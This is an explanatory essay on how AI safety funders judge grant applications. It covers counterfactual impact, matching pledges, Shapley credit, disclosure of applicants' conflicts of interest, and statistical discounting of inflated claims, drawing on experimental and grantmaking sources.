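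Staying silent doesn't necessarily help, because evaluators will guess. In an account of his grants programme that the SSC Podcast recorded, Scott Alexander describes reviewers whose guesses became convoluted. They reasoned that such a clever applicant must know of a more suitable funder and be using Alexander's money only as a backup. If the other funder said no, that would be strong evidence against the project. They therefore recommended rejecting people who otherwise looked amazing.

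A threat to quit is especially hard to assess. If the funder pays, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have left. If it refuses and the applicant continues, the threat may still have been sincere, because a friend may have lent money or another job may have fallen through. The training programme AI Safety Camp titled one public appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. In a later appeal, it wrote that it was out of funding and needed money for stipends and salaries to hold a tenth edition. The programme was still running in 2026, but that doesn't show that the warnings were false or made in bad faith, because they may have brought in the money that kept it going.

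Applicants can partly avoid this problem by reporting facts instead of intentions. The researcher can list the other application and its decision date, say what happened to their last two unfunded projects, and name the smallest amount for which they would start the work. Another funder could confirm some of this, though a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker writes in *Select examples of adverse selection* that other funders often don't think to ask whether the fund has already rejected a project. If the researcher would do half the work anyway, they can also ask for less money. A grant of $22,500 that bought the same improvement would bring the price back to $200,000 per unit.

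### Matching pledges

Some applicants report that a donor has promised to match the funder's grant. Suppose a donor pledges $22,500 for the benchmark on condition that someone else pays the other half. If the donor really wouldn't pay without the grant, the funder gets the benefit of the whole project for half its cost. If the donor would pay regardless, the researcher already has half the budget, and the grant buys only the difference between a half-funded project and a fully funded one.

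Even a matching donation that really depends on the grant may add little. If the donor would otherwise give the $22,500 to an equally good safety project, the match only moves money from one project to another, and the funder should subtract what the other project loses. The applicant should therefore say what the donor will do with the money if the match fails, or say that they don't know.

A condition can also be genuine but already met. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first round of *Lightcone Commons* conditional on $10 million from other funders. When Habryka announced the round, his tentative list of other contributions came to about $14 million. If those contributions came through, a new donor's money could still pay for good projects, but it would not cause Tallinn to give any more.

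The platform gives matching pledges no special treatment, and evaluators weigh them like any other evidence of cost-effectiveness. One commenter who had used matching on an earlier platform welcomed the change because "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". The commenter also said it would be odd if grants from Coefficient Giving could match money that Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, gives through the platform.

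### When everyone claims the whole result

Suppose two funders each pay half of the $45,000, and the project needs both halves. Each funder can truthfully say that the benchmark would not exist without its money, and the researcher can truthfully say the same about their work. Someone who adds up the achievements that funders and grantees report will therefore count one benchmark three times.

Counterfactual shares can sum to more than one even when nobody exaggerates, because each claim compares the actual world with a different alternative. They can also sum to less than one. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and Sempere points out that each man's counterfactual impact was zero, because the other would have invented it anyway.

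The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which credits each party with the average of what it adds when it joins a project, taken over every possible order of joining. If a project needs two funders, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds everything. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Newton and Leibniz also get half each for calculus. The shares always sum to the total.

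Sempere argues that people should use the Shapley value to make decisions as well as to divide credit. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each could claim all 15 units for the joint project. If they compare that 15 with 10, they choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both prefer to act alone.

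But a donor who compares whole outcomes can avoid this mistake. If both donors plan to fund separate projects, Alice can see that switching to the joint one by herself would reduce the total from 20 to 10. If both have already settled on the joint project, though, leaving by herself would reduce the total from 15 to 10, so she stays. Counterfactual reasoning can therefore keep them on the worse plan, but they would switch to the better one if they talked.

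The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. If the researcher counts, each funder's credit for the benchmark falls from a half to a third. In an invented example from Sempere, a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people to use an Indian state's vaccination service. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate agencies that are all needed.

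A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 against choosing actions by one's share of the total benefit. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform together. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people alone while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Your share of the miners is 25, which is more than ten, but if you join the platform, the ten die and no more miners are saved. A funder deciding where its money will do the most good is in a similar position when it knows that someone else will pay for the benchmark. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for dividing credit or agreeing on who pays what.

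### Funders who wait for others to pay

A funder that takes this reasoning to its extreme will never pay for anything that another funder might support. Sempere describes a version of Alice who waits until Bob has given his half and then claims all 15 units for herself. If Bob reasons the same way, neither gives first. If two funders each leave half of all good projects to the other, and choose them independently, a quarter of the projects receive no money and another quarter receive two offers.

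Waiting also gives donors a reason to keep their plans private. In 2014 GiveWell described a donor who had told its staff of a plan to give $1 million to a charity. The donor thought the charity could use more than the roughly $6 million GiveWell estimated. If GiveWell had then directed $1 million less of other donors' money to the charity, the donor's gift would in effect have gone to other charities, and the donor would have had reason to regret telling GiveWell.

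*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues more broadly that careless counterfactual reasoning leads people to misjudge their own contribution and make worse decisions, and it recommends the Shapley value wherever people cooperate. It disagrees with Parfit's argument largely about whether other people's choices are fixed. In his example, the fifth rescuer will come whatever you do. But funders meet again every few months, and one that always pays for projects the others left to it may start to hide its plans or wait too. If the second funder has already signed a contract for the benchmark, the first should spend its money elsewhere. If both are still deciding, they can talk and share the cost.

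Under Lightcone Commons' rule, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. If one has $2 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $30,000 and $15,000 for a $45,000 benchmark. If one thinks a project deserves up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest. The rule works only if funders rank projects honestly, because a funder that expects the others to pay for the benchmark can still rank it low and save its own share.

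## Disclosing salary, status and career benefits

Two funders can split the cost of a benchmark only if each knows that the other is considering it, and the applicant is best placed to tell them. The applicant also knows what the grant would do for their pay and career, and whether any evaluator is a friend. An evaluator who knows about the pay and career benefits can see how much the applicant would gain even if the project failed.

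No AI safety funder appears to require a full disclosure of this kind, though several ask for parts of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's older form came closest on money, with questions about staff pay and other funders. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that makes AI safety grants, put an optional box on its 2024 form for sensitive details "such as potential conflicts of interest". Its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) also requires applicants to confirm their connections to the institute and supply an itemised budget. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* lists first-stage questions about collaborators, past research and the reasons for the budget, but none about other applications, ties to evaluators or personal benefit. None of these funders' questions covers what a grant would do for the applicant's career. The checklist below is therefore a proposal.

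### A checklist and a model disclosure

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Pay | Pay requested, current pay and likely pay without the grant, all for the same number of months, plus any company shares that would gain from the work |
| Career | Credentials, contacts, jobs or later applications that the grant would help with |
| Other money | Pending applications, recent refusals, and what happens if two funders agree |
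| Ties | Any evaluator who is a friend, relative, housemate or colleague, past or present |
| A stranger in charge | Whether the applicant would recommend the project at the same price if an equally able stranger ran it |

A disclosure of pay needs a comparison because the same sum is a raise for some applicants and a pay cut for others. The disclosure should also include shares, because an applicant who owns part of a business can receive the grant and also gain if the work makes the business more valuable. When the Long-Term Future Fund published its grants in 2023, a reader asked how it dealt with this possibility for grantees at for-profit companies.

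Ties to evaluators are hard to avoid in a field this small. If an applicant discloses one, the evaluator can step aside or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Evaluators can have interests of their own. For example, *Lightcone Commons* pays them 2% of the money they recommend.

The last question helps applicants separate their belief in the project from their wish to be the one doing it. They may have a good reason to answer no, such as being the only one with the necessary data. The benchmark researcher would still recommend the project, but realises that they would want a stranger to find a second interested group first, and that doubt applies equally to their own application. Applicants who have talked themselves into a project will sincerely answer yes, so an evaluator learns little from a plain yes.

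With invented details to match the rest of the example, the disclosure could read:

> Of the $45,000, $39,000 is my pay for six months and $6,000 is for computing. I now earn $27,000 per six months as a research assistant, on a contract that ends in January. I expect the software job I would otherwise take to pay about $55,000 for six months. The benchmark would be my first publication as lead author, and I plan to use it to apply for AI safety research jobs in autumn 2027. One other funder has this proposal, and I will accept only one grant. I took a course with one of your evaluators in 2025, and we are still in touch. I would recommend funding an equally able stranger to run this project at this price, but only after a second outside group showed interest in the tests.

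Applicants can reasonably expect the funder to keep these disclosures private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants, worth $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave them out of its public report. In a now-closed call for proposals, Open Philanthropy let applicants choose whether it could share their materials with other potential funders.

### How large the private gain can be

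The researcher's disclosure gives a figure for the pay but not for the credential, which may be worth more. The best measurement of a credential's effect comes from *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), whose title refers to the tendency of past success to bring more success. The paper followed recent PhD graduates in the Netherlands who applied for a €250,000 early-career grant from the national research funder. To separate the effect of winning from the effect of being good, it compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups had almost identical review scores.

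Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later research grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. About 26% of the winners later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, against 10% of the losers. By 2018, ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers.

Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led to more publications or citations, so better research probably doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Winners who applied also succeeded more often, about 44% of the time compared with 25% for losers. Later reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

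The Dutch programme may be an extreme case. Across fourteen funding programmes in Europe and North America, about 20% of applicants just above the funding cutoff won a later grant, compared with 18% of those just below it. A difference that small could be due to chance.

The €180,000 is research money that the winners could not simply keep, but the professorships are closer to a personal gain. If a full professorship raised someone's pay by €30,000 a year for twenty years, a nine-percentage-point higher chance of getting one would be worth €54,000 in expected pay. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for AI safety grants. A $45,000 grant is less prestigious than the Dutch one, though the next employer in a small field is more likely to have heard of the funder. The benchmark researcher can't honestly put a dollar value on this benefit and would do better to name the jobs they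 hope to get.

### Low pay as a screen

Funders can also try to keep the private gain small. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new and unproven grantees about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry. The benchmark researcher's $39,000 is 71% of the $55,000 they expect from a software job. When a reader asked why the fund didn't base its grants on academic pay instead, another reader replied that much of a professor's compensation is prestige and tenure, while the fund could really only offer money. The Dutch results suggest that a grant can bring some prestige too.

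A pay cut discourages people who only want money, because they can earn more elsewhere. It has less effect on someone who wants the credential and regards the $16,000 they give up as an investment in their career. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the pay cut whether the applicant cares about AI safety or expects to earn the money back later.

Low pay also turns away people who can't afford to accept it. If the researcher supports a parent and needs $45,000 to get through six months, they would have to take the software job, while a less committed applicant with savings could accept the grant. Even among MATS alumni, only a minority said they would have taken part unpaid, and many of the others may simply have had rent to pay.

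A flat stipend screens applicants unevenly. The $39,000 stipend is a sacrifice for someone who could earn $55,000 and a large raise for someone who could earn $25,000. Paying each person 70% of what they could earn elsewhere would require the same proportional sacrifice from both, but it would reward applicants who overstate that figure. Someone who claims $65,000 instead of $55,000 would gain $7,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to mention an actual job offer or a published salary if they have one.

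The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears and makes advance payments only in exceptional circumstances, whereas Foresight Institute usually pays the whole grant at once. The Alignment Project's applicants are organisations, which can often cover a month or two of wages. An individual without savings often can't, so paying individuals in arrears would exclude poorer applicants without discouraging opportunists. Past unpaid work, such as weekends spent on a pilot, is better evidence of commitment than willingness to wait for payment, though relying on it also disadvantages people without free weekends.

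### When the career benefit is the point

Some funders pay for people to enter the field, so helping the applicant's career is part of what they want. EA Funds says its Transformative AI Fund supports training for researchers and practitioners. In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made such grants since 2019, wrote that recipients often moved into useful work fairly quickly, but that the fund had little data on what they were doing several years later.

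For the funder, a career benefit counts as impact if the person stays in the field and does work that would not otherwise have happened. If they leave, the skills and credentials they gained are a private benefit, except for any good they do elsewhere. A job in AI safety can be both a private benefit and impact, because the researcher earns a salary while contributing to the field. An applicant should therefore list the job under both personal benefit and impact, but count it only once in the total.

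The calculation resembles the one for the project. If *s* is the chance that the person works in the field with the grant, *t* is the chance without it, and *W* is the value of their work beyond what a replacement would have done, the career impact is

(*s* − *t*) × *W*.

Suppose the grant raises the chance that the benchmark researcher spends the next three years in AI safety from 50% to 60%, and that those years would be worth half a unit more than a replacement's. The career benefit is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 units. Adding it to the benchmark's 0.1125 units lowers the price from $400,000 to about $277,000 per unit. A funder with a limit of $300,000 per unit would now pay, solely because of guesses about the ten-point increase and the value of three years' work. The researcher therefore keeps the benchmark's figure at 0.1125 and reports the career benefit separately, so the funder can accept,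 reduce or ignore it.

Applicants can easily count this benefit twice. They might write that the benchmark matters partly because it "builds the field", and then list their own entry into the field as another benefit. They might also claim the full value of their later work, although they had an even chance of doing it anyway. The Dutch study suggests a less obvious mistake, which is to claim impact when a grant helps its winner beat an equally good candidate to a job. The winner gains a salary, but *W* is zero, so the field doesn't benefit. Applicants can claim impact only for work they add.

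The researcher could write:

> I think this grant would raise the chance that I work in AI safety for the next three years from 50% to 60%. I have not included this in my estimate for the benchmark. If I leave the field, I will keep the credential, and you will have paid only for the benchmark.

If a grant pays only for training, this estimate accounts for nearly all of its impact, and *t* deserves the most attention. An applicant who already has a job offer in the field may gain a great deal personally while adding little impact.

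### Whether disclosure makes advice more honest

Disclosing a speaker's interest can leave listeners worse off, although in theory it should help them allow for that interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found this in an experiment with jars of coins, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators, who earned more for accurate guesses, read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value.

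One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For some of these advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. Cain, whose doctoral thesis of the same title reports the experiment in full, gives $18.16 as the average amount in the jars.

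| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised advisers' suggested figures by $4.00. Estimators discounted those figures by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden. Their errors grew and they earned less, while advisers earned more.

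The evidence about the advisers is stronger than the evidence about the estimators. The increases in exaggeration and in the size of errors were statistically significant, but the extra discounting and the loss of pay fell just short of significance. The average guess after disclosure happened to be almost exactly right, because everyone tended to underestimate the jars and inflated advice pushed guesses towards the truth. Errors still grew because individual guesses were more scattered.

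The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of real houses and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict. A later replication confirmed that disclosure made the advice more biased. The replication alone found little or no effect of disclosure on the people receiving the advice, but in the combined results disclosure lost them money.

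*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two possible reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel less obliged to be fair after giving a warning. Follow-up experiments supported the second reason more strongly. People judged misleading advice less unethical if it followed a disclosure. An applicant who has just admitted to needing the salary might likewise feel freer to write 80%. Settling the estimates before writing the disclosure could guard against this, though nobody seems to have tested it.

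Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two prize draws, and some advisers won something only if the person they advised chose the worse one. Among people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. They trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing. The pressure fell when people could decide in private or after a delay. Evaluators can usually do both, but an applicant who writes about unpaid rent is still appealing to sympathy, so it is better to state the amounts and leave out the hardship.

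### When disclosure restrains advisers

Later experiments show that disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help strangers guess how many dots in a grid were filled in. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, they overstated the number by an average of 92 dots if they had to disclose it and 29 if they did not. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. When nobody would find out, 63% chose the scheme with the conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The people they advised were correct 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without.

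An applicant can't avoid wanting the salary, so the first of these results is the closer comparison for pay. An applicant who has to report an avoidable conflict may decide to remove it, for example by giving up shares in a company or asking a friend not to evaluate the application.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often tell them to put clients first. Disclosure tended to make amateurs' advice worse where people expected advice to be self-interested. Grant applicants might respond either way, depending on whether people in the field see an application as a forecast or a sales pitch.

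Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the favourable results. In some of these experiments, listeners learned how good earlier advice had been or could punish bad advisers. But the advisers often knew the true answer to within a narrow range, so anyone who gave an answer outside it was plainly lying. Real advisers are more often sincerely biased, and nobody can prove they are lying. This objection applies less to the parts of an application that someone can check, such as current pay or a pending application, than to the 80% chance of success, where it applies fully because the researcher could defend the figure as an honest opinion whatever happened.

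Concern for reputation might achieve some of what disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers in a coin-jar experiment who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But many AI safety applicants want only one grant, so they have less of a reputation to lose.

### Practised evaluators

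Most of the listeners in these experiments were amateurs who met one adviser at a time. Evaluators read many applications, can ask questions and already know that applicants want to be paid. They can also compare an applicant's claims with a disinterested opinion. In the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, a second adviser without a conflict helped only under nearly perfect conditions, when listeners had both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and were given conflicted advice that was clearly biased.

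Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to make readers adjust for disclosed conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Showing reviewers the authors' disclosures made no difference to how they rated quality. Reviewers believed that they could correct for conflicts, but the scores they gave averaged 2.69, and the scores they said they would otherwise have given averaged 2.67. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), a trial with French general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that such information had a large effect on doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions.

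Reviewers can sometimes reasonably ignore a disclosure, because a manuscript by an author with a conflict can still be sound and they can examine its methods. Grant evaluators have less to examine, so they should arguably give more weight to the applicant's interests. But UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that the journal's reviewers probably lacked clear guidance on how a conflict should change their evaluation, and grant evaluators could easily have the same problem.

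Evaluators need less guidance on some checklist items than on others. Suppose the benchmark researcher left out the application to the second funder. The evaluator would then consider only whether the researcher would continue part time or drop the project without the grant, and would put the share that depends on the grant at 0.71 instead of 0.5. Each unit would appear to cost $280,000 instead of $400,000, low enough for a funder with a limit of $300,000. An evaluator who learns of the second application knows to change that share. Learning that the researcher hopes for a better job in autumn 2027 gives the evaluator a reason to look harder at the 80%, but doesn't show how far to lower it.

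## How far to discount an applicant's claims

An evaluator who thinks a claim of 80% is too high still has to decide how far to lower it. That reduction is the discount. Cutting every claim in half is simple, but it treats a careful estimate the same as a wild one. A better method is to average the claim with an estimate based on similar projects, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

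### Averaging a claim with experience

BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by its users' ratings, faces the same problem. A beer with three perfect ratings may be superb, or the ratings may come from the brewer's friends. In 2011 the site added ten imaginary ratings to each beer's real ones, each set at 3.66 out of 5, the average for all beers. A beer with three five-star ratings then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

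In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against multiplying several guesses together and giving to whichever charity has the highest result. He said donors should adjust a rough estimate towards the value of a typical project, which he called the prior, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

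If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the right answer is an average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances. The weight on the estimate is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of real differences between projects and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's errors. Suppose typical projects are worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new one is worth 10. If the estimate's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the evaluator should believe 5. If their standard deviation is 10, the evaluator should believe 0.1.

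Karnofsky also thought that donors who take estimates at face value give charities an incentive to announce that they work on the most impressive-sounding problem and to disclose nothing that might lower the estimates.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows the average value of a dollar given to charity, or even which charities to average over. The number of imaginary ratings is also a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site reduced it.

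### Why the best-looking applications disappoint

Funders would need to be sceptical even if every applicant were honest. They pick the projects with the highest estimates, and an estimate can be high because the project is good or because the error was in its favour. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so an evaluator who trusts it will overestimate the project's value by that much on average. With thirty projects, the expected overestimate is about 2.

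The problem shrinks when the projects' true values differ. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. The original article gave the average overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) acknowledges.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally rough, the project with the highest one is still the best bet. But the funder should expect less from it than estimated, which matters when deciding whether it meets the funding bar.

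When some estimates are rougher than others, however, the funder will also choose badly. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice between thirty charities, fifteen with good evidence behind them and fifteen speculative. In both groups the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced charities and 200 for the speculative ones. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually because of a large error. Picking the highest estimate among only the well-evidenced charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest overall.

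Smith and Winkler's correction uses the same weights as Karnofsky's, which here are 0.8 for the well-evidenced estimates and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With these weights, titotal chose correctly between the top charity in each group about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

Claims about existential risk resemble the speculative group, but that doesn't mean they always deserve a weight of 0.2. In the simulation, true effects varied by the same amount in both groups. If the true effects of speculative projects vary four times as much as those of ordinary ones, their estimates can be four times as rough and still deserve the same weight.

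### A discount worked through

Applicants' claims are biased as well as imprecise, so the evaluator has to correct for average inflation before weighting them. The following example uses invented figures. It measures value per dollar in multiples of the funding bar, on a logarithmic scale where adding 0.3 doubles the value and adding 1 multiplies it by ten. A project exactly at the bar scores 0.

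The evaluator believes that the typical project is worth half the bar, which is −0.3 on a log10 scale where the bar is 0, and that the standard deviation is 0.4. About 23% of projects are then above the bar, and fewer than one in a thousand is worth at least ten times the bar. Applicants inflate their claims by 0.4 on average, a factor of 2.5. Their claims also have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, so about a third of claims are off by more than a factor of four even after the evaluator corrects for the average inflation.

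An applicant claims ten times the bar, which is 1 on this scale. Removing the average inflation leaves 0.6. The weight on the claim is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.308, so the evaluator's new estimate is

−0.3 + 0.308 × (0.6 + 0.3) = −0.02,

or 0.95 times the bar. This is the median: the project is as likely to be worth more as less. The mean is higher, at 1.27, because the project might be worth several times the bar but cannot be worth less than nothing in this model. A funder who makes many grants and cares about their total value should compare the mean with the bar, so this applicant gets the money.

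Suppose two applicants each privately believe that their project is worth four times the bar. One multiplies that by 2.5 and writes 10, while the other writes 4.

| Applicant | Private belief | Claim | Evaluator divides by | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Honest | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Honest, and the evaluator knows it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.27 |

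The exaggerator gets the grant and the honest applicant doesn't, although their projects are equally good and they believe the same thing about them. Under this rule, an applicant has to claim about 4.6 times the bar to get funded. Someone who believes their project is worth 1.9 times the bar but claims 4.75 will therefore also beat the honest applicant, with a project they think is half as good.

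The benchmark application has the same problem. For a funder willing to pay $500,000 per unit, the claim is 8.9 times the bar in the first draft and 1.25 times in the honest revision. After the flat discount, the means are 1.23 and 0.67, so the funder would pay for the first draft and reject the revision.

Because 2.5 is the average exaggeration, dividing every applicant's figures by it undervalues applicants who exaggerate less and overvalues those who exaggerate more. Honest applicants may respond by inflating their figures or by not applying. Either response raises the average inflation, so the funder has to discount more, which puts honest applicants at a greater disadvantage.

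### Letting the discount depend on evidence

To avoid this, the evaluator needs evidence that distinguishes one applicant or claim from another, and the most direct kind is a track record. Suppose part of the random error in claims arises because some people habitually exaggerate more than others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the average. If the evaluator can compare three of an applicant's past claims with how the projects turned out, the best estimate of that person's inflation is halfway between the average inflation and the inflation in their own record. For the honest applicant, whose record shows no inflation, the evaluator's mean estimate rises from 0.96 to 1.14, which is enough to get the grant.

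But few applicants have three finished projects, and the good that even a finished project did is hard to measure. A newcomer can instead provide evidence for the claim itself. If good supporting data cut the random error from 0.6 to 0.3, the honest applicant's mean would rise to 1.22, even if the evaluator still assumed average inflation. This is why the base rates in the revised benchmark application matter. Knowing that the researcher was honest would raise the revision's mean only from 0.67 to 0.89, because an honest guess can still be too high by chance. If the evaluator also accepted that the data had halved the error, the mean would reach 1.05 and the funder would pay.

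The size of a claim is also evidence about its reliability. Under the formula in the worked example, a bigger claim always gets a higher estimate, and someone who claimed a thousand times the bar would get a mean of 5.2. That is absurd if most people who make such claims are careless or lying. Karnofsky avoided the problem by assuming the error grows with the claim. If the values of typical projects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of *X* has an error with a standard deviation of *X*, the evaluator's estimate should be *X* / (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01.

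A bigger claim can also lower the estimate under milder assumptions. Suppose half of applicants are careful, with an error of 0.3, and half are careless, with an error of 1.2. For simplicity, neither group inflates on average, and the evaluator can tell them apart only by their claims. A claim of 4 times the bar then gives a mean of 1.41, a claim of 10 gives 1.37, and a claim of 100 gives 1.25, because the bigger the claim, the more likely a careless applicant made it. A commenter on *The optimizer’s curse and wrong way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that makes this point about top performers. The commenter suspects that it also applies when people compare AI safety research with something as predictable as giving cash to the poor.

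An evaluator who reasons like this stops rewarding extravagant claims but still rewards moderate ones. Raising a claim from 1.6 to 4, also a factor of 2.5, would increase the mean from 1.08 to 1.41.

### When other funders have said no

Evaluators also have to discount their own enthusiasm when no one else shares it. Zach Stein-Perlman warns new grantmakers that a project they rate higher than their peers do is probably worse than they think. This is the winner's curse, which economists know from auctions. A reader of Gelman's post explains that the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. Among funders the result is adverse selection, in which the offers that reach a funder tend to be worse than they look because others with better information turned them down.

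Suppose that 500 of 1,000 projects are good and 500 are bad. Three funders judge them independently, and each is right 80% of the time. One of them, Dana, likes 400 of the good projects and 100 of the bad ones, so a project she likes has an 80% chance of being good. The other two funders both reject 16 of those 400 good projects and 64 of those 100 bad ones, so a project that Dana likes but both of them have refused has only a 20% chance of being good.

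| What Dana knows about the other two funders | Chance that a project she likes is good |
|---|---|
| Neither looked at it | 80% |
| Neither is funding it, and each had an even chance of having looked | 64% |
| One refused it and the other never looked | 50% |
| Both refused it | 20% |

Dana's opinion of the project is the same in every row, but her conclusion should depend on why nobody else is funding it. A quick message to the other funders could move her estimate from 64% to either 80% or 20%. Stein-Perlman recommends asking, though he notes that some of what other grantmakers know is secret or would take too long to explain.

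A project that other funders have refused may still be good. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, whose author volunteered for the Long-Term Future Fund, lists other reasons why a project may have no money: nobody looked at it, or someone rejected it by mistake or for reasons that don't matter to the new funder. The author thinks it is risky to always assume adverse selection, because funding in this field is far from efficient. Now that the fund has closed, some small projects will lack money because they have one fewer place to apply.

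The numbers in Dana's table also depend on the funders making independent mistakes. If the other two relied on the same referee, the second refusal adds no information, and the chance is 50%, not 20%. Likewise, three funders who all liked the benchmark application may just have read the same exaggerated draft.

Having several funders also gives bad projects more chances. In this example, each funder accepts a bad project 20% of the time, so a bad project that applies to all three has a 49% chance of getting funded. If the project is merely useless, the funder wastes some money. If it is harmful, one funder's mistake is enough to cause harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

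### Fixed corrections from past overruns

Governments have long corrected for optimism in proposals, though more for construction than for research. In 2003 the UK Treasury told departments to add a percentage to the estimated cost of public projects to allow for optimism bias. The percentages, which came from a review of 50 large projects, went up to 24% for the capital cost of a standard building and 200% for equipment and development projects. Planners were supposed to start with the highest figure and reduce it as they showed they had dealt with particular risks, to as little as 2% for the building and 10% for the equipment.

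The following year Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, helped produce similar corrections for the UK's transport department. He sorted past projects into reference classes, such as roads and railways, and looked at how far the projects in each class had gone over budget. A railway planner had to add 40% to the estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

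The Treasury's method gives a planner with good evidence a smaller correction, which avoids the worst fault of a flat discount. A fixed percentage also gives planners a reason to understate their costs a little more, although this is harder to do if someone checks the estimate line by line. The Treasury can calculate its corrections because the final cost of a railway is eventually known. An AI safety funder could build a similar table for missed deadlines, starting with data like the twelve projects the benchmark researcher looked up. It couldn't do this for existential-risk relevance, because nobody has measured how accurate past claims of relevance were.

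The closest published example from a large AI safety funder comes from its work on global health and animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes an organisation that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for effective charities. A survey of its donors suggested that 15% of the money came from people who had already come across effective giving elsewhere, so staff discounted the total by 15%. That left $2.27 raised per dollar spent, above the funder's minimum of $2. A discount of more than 25% would have put the organisation below that minimum. Because staff based the discount on the organisation's own donors, an honest applicant would not be marked down for other applicants' exaggeration.

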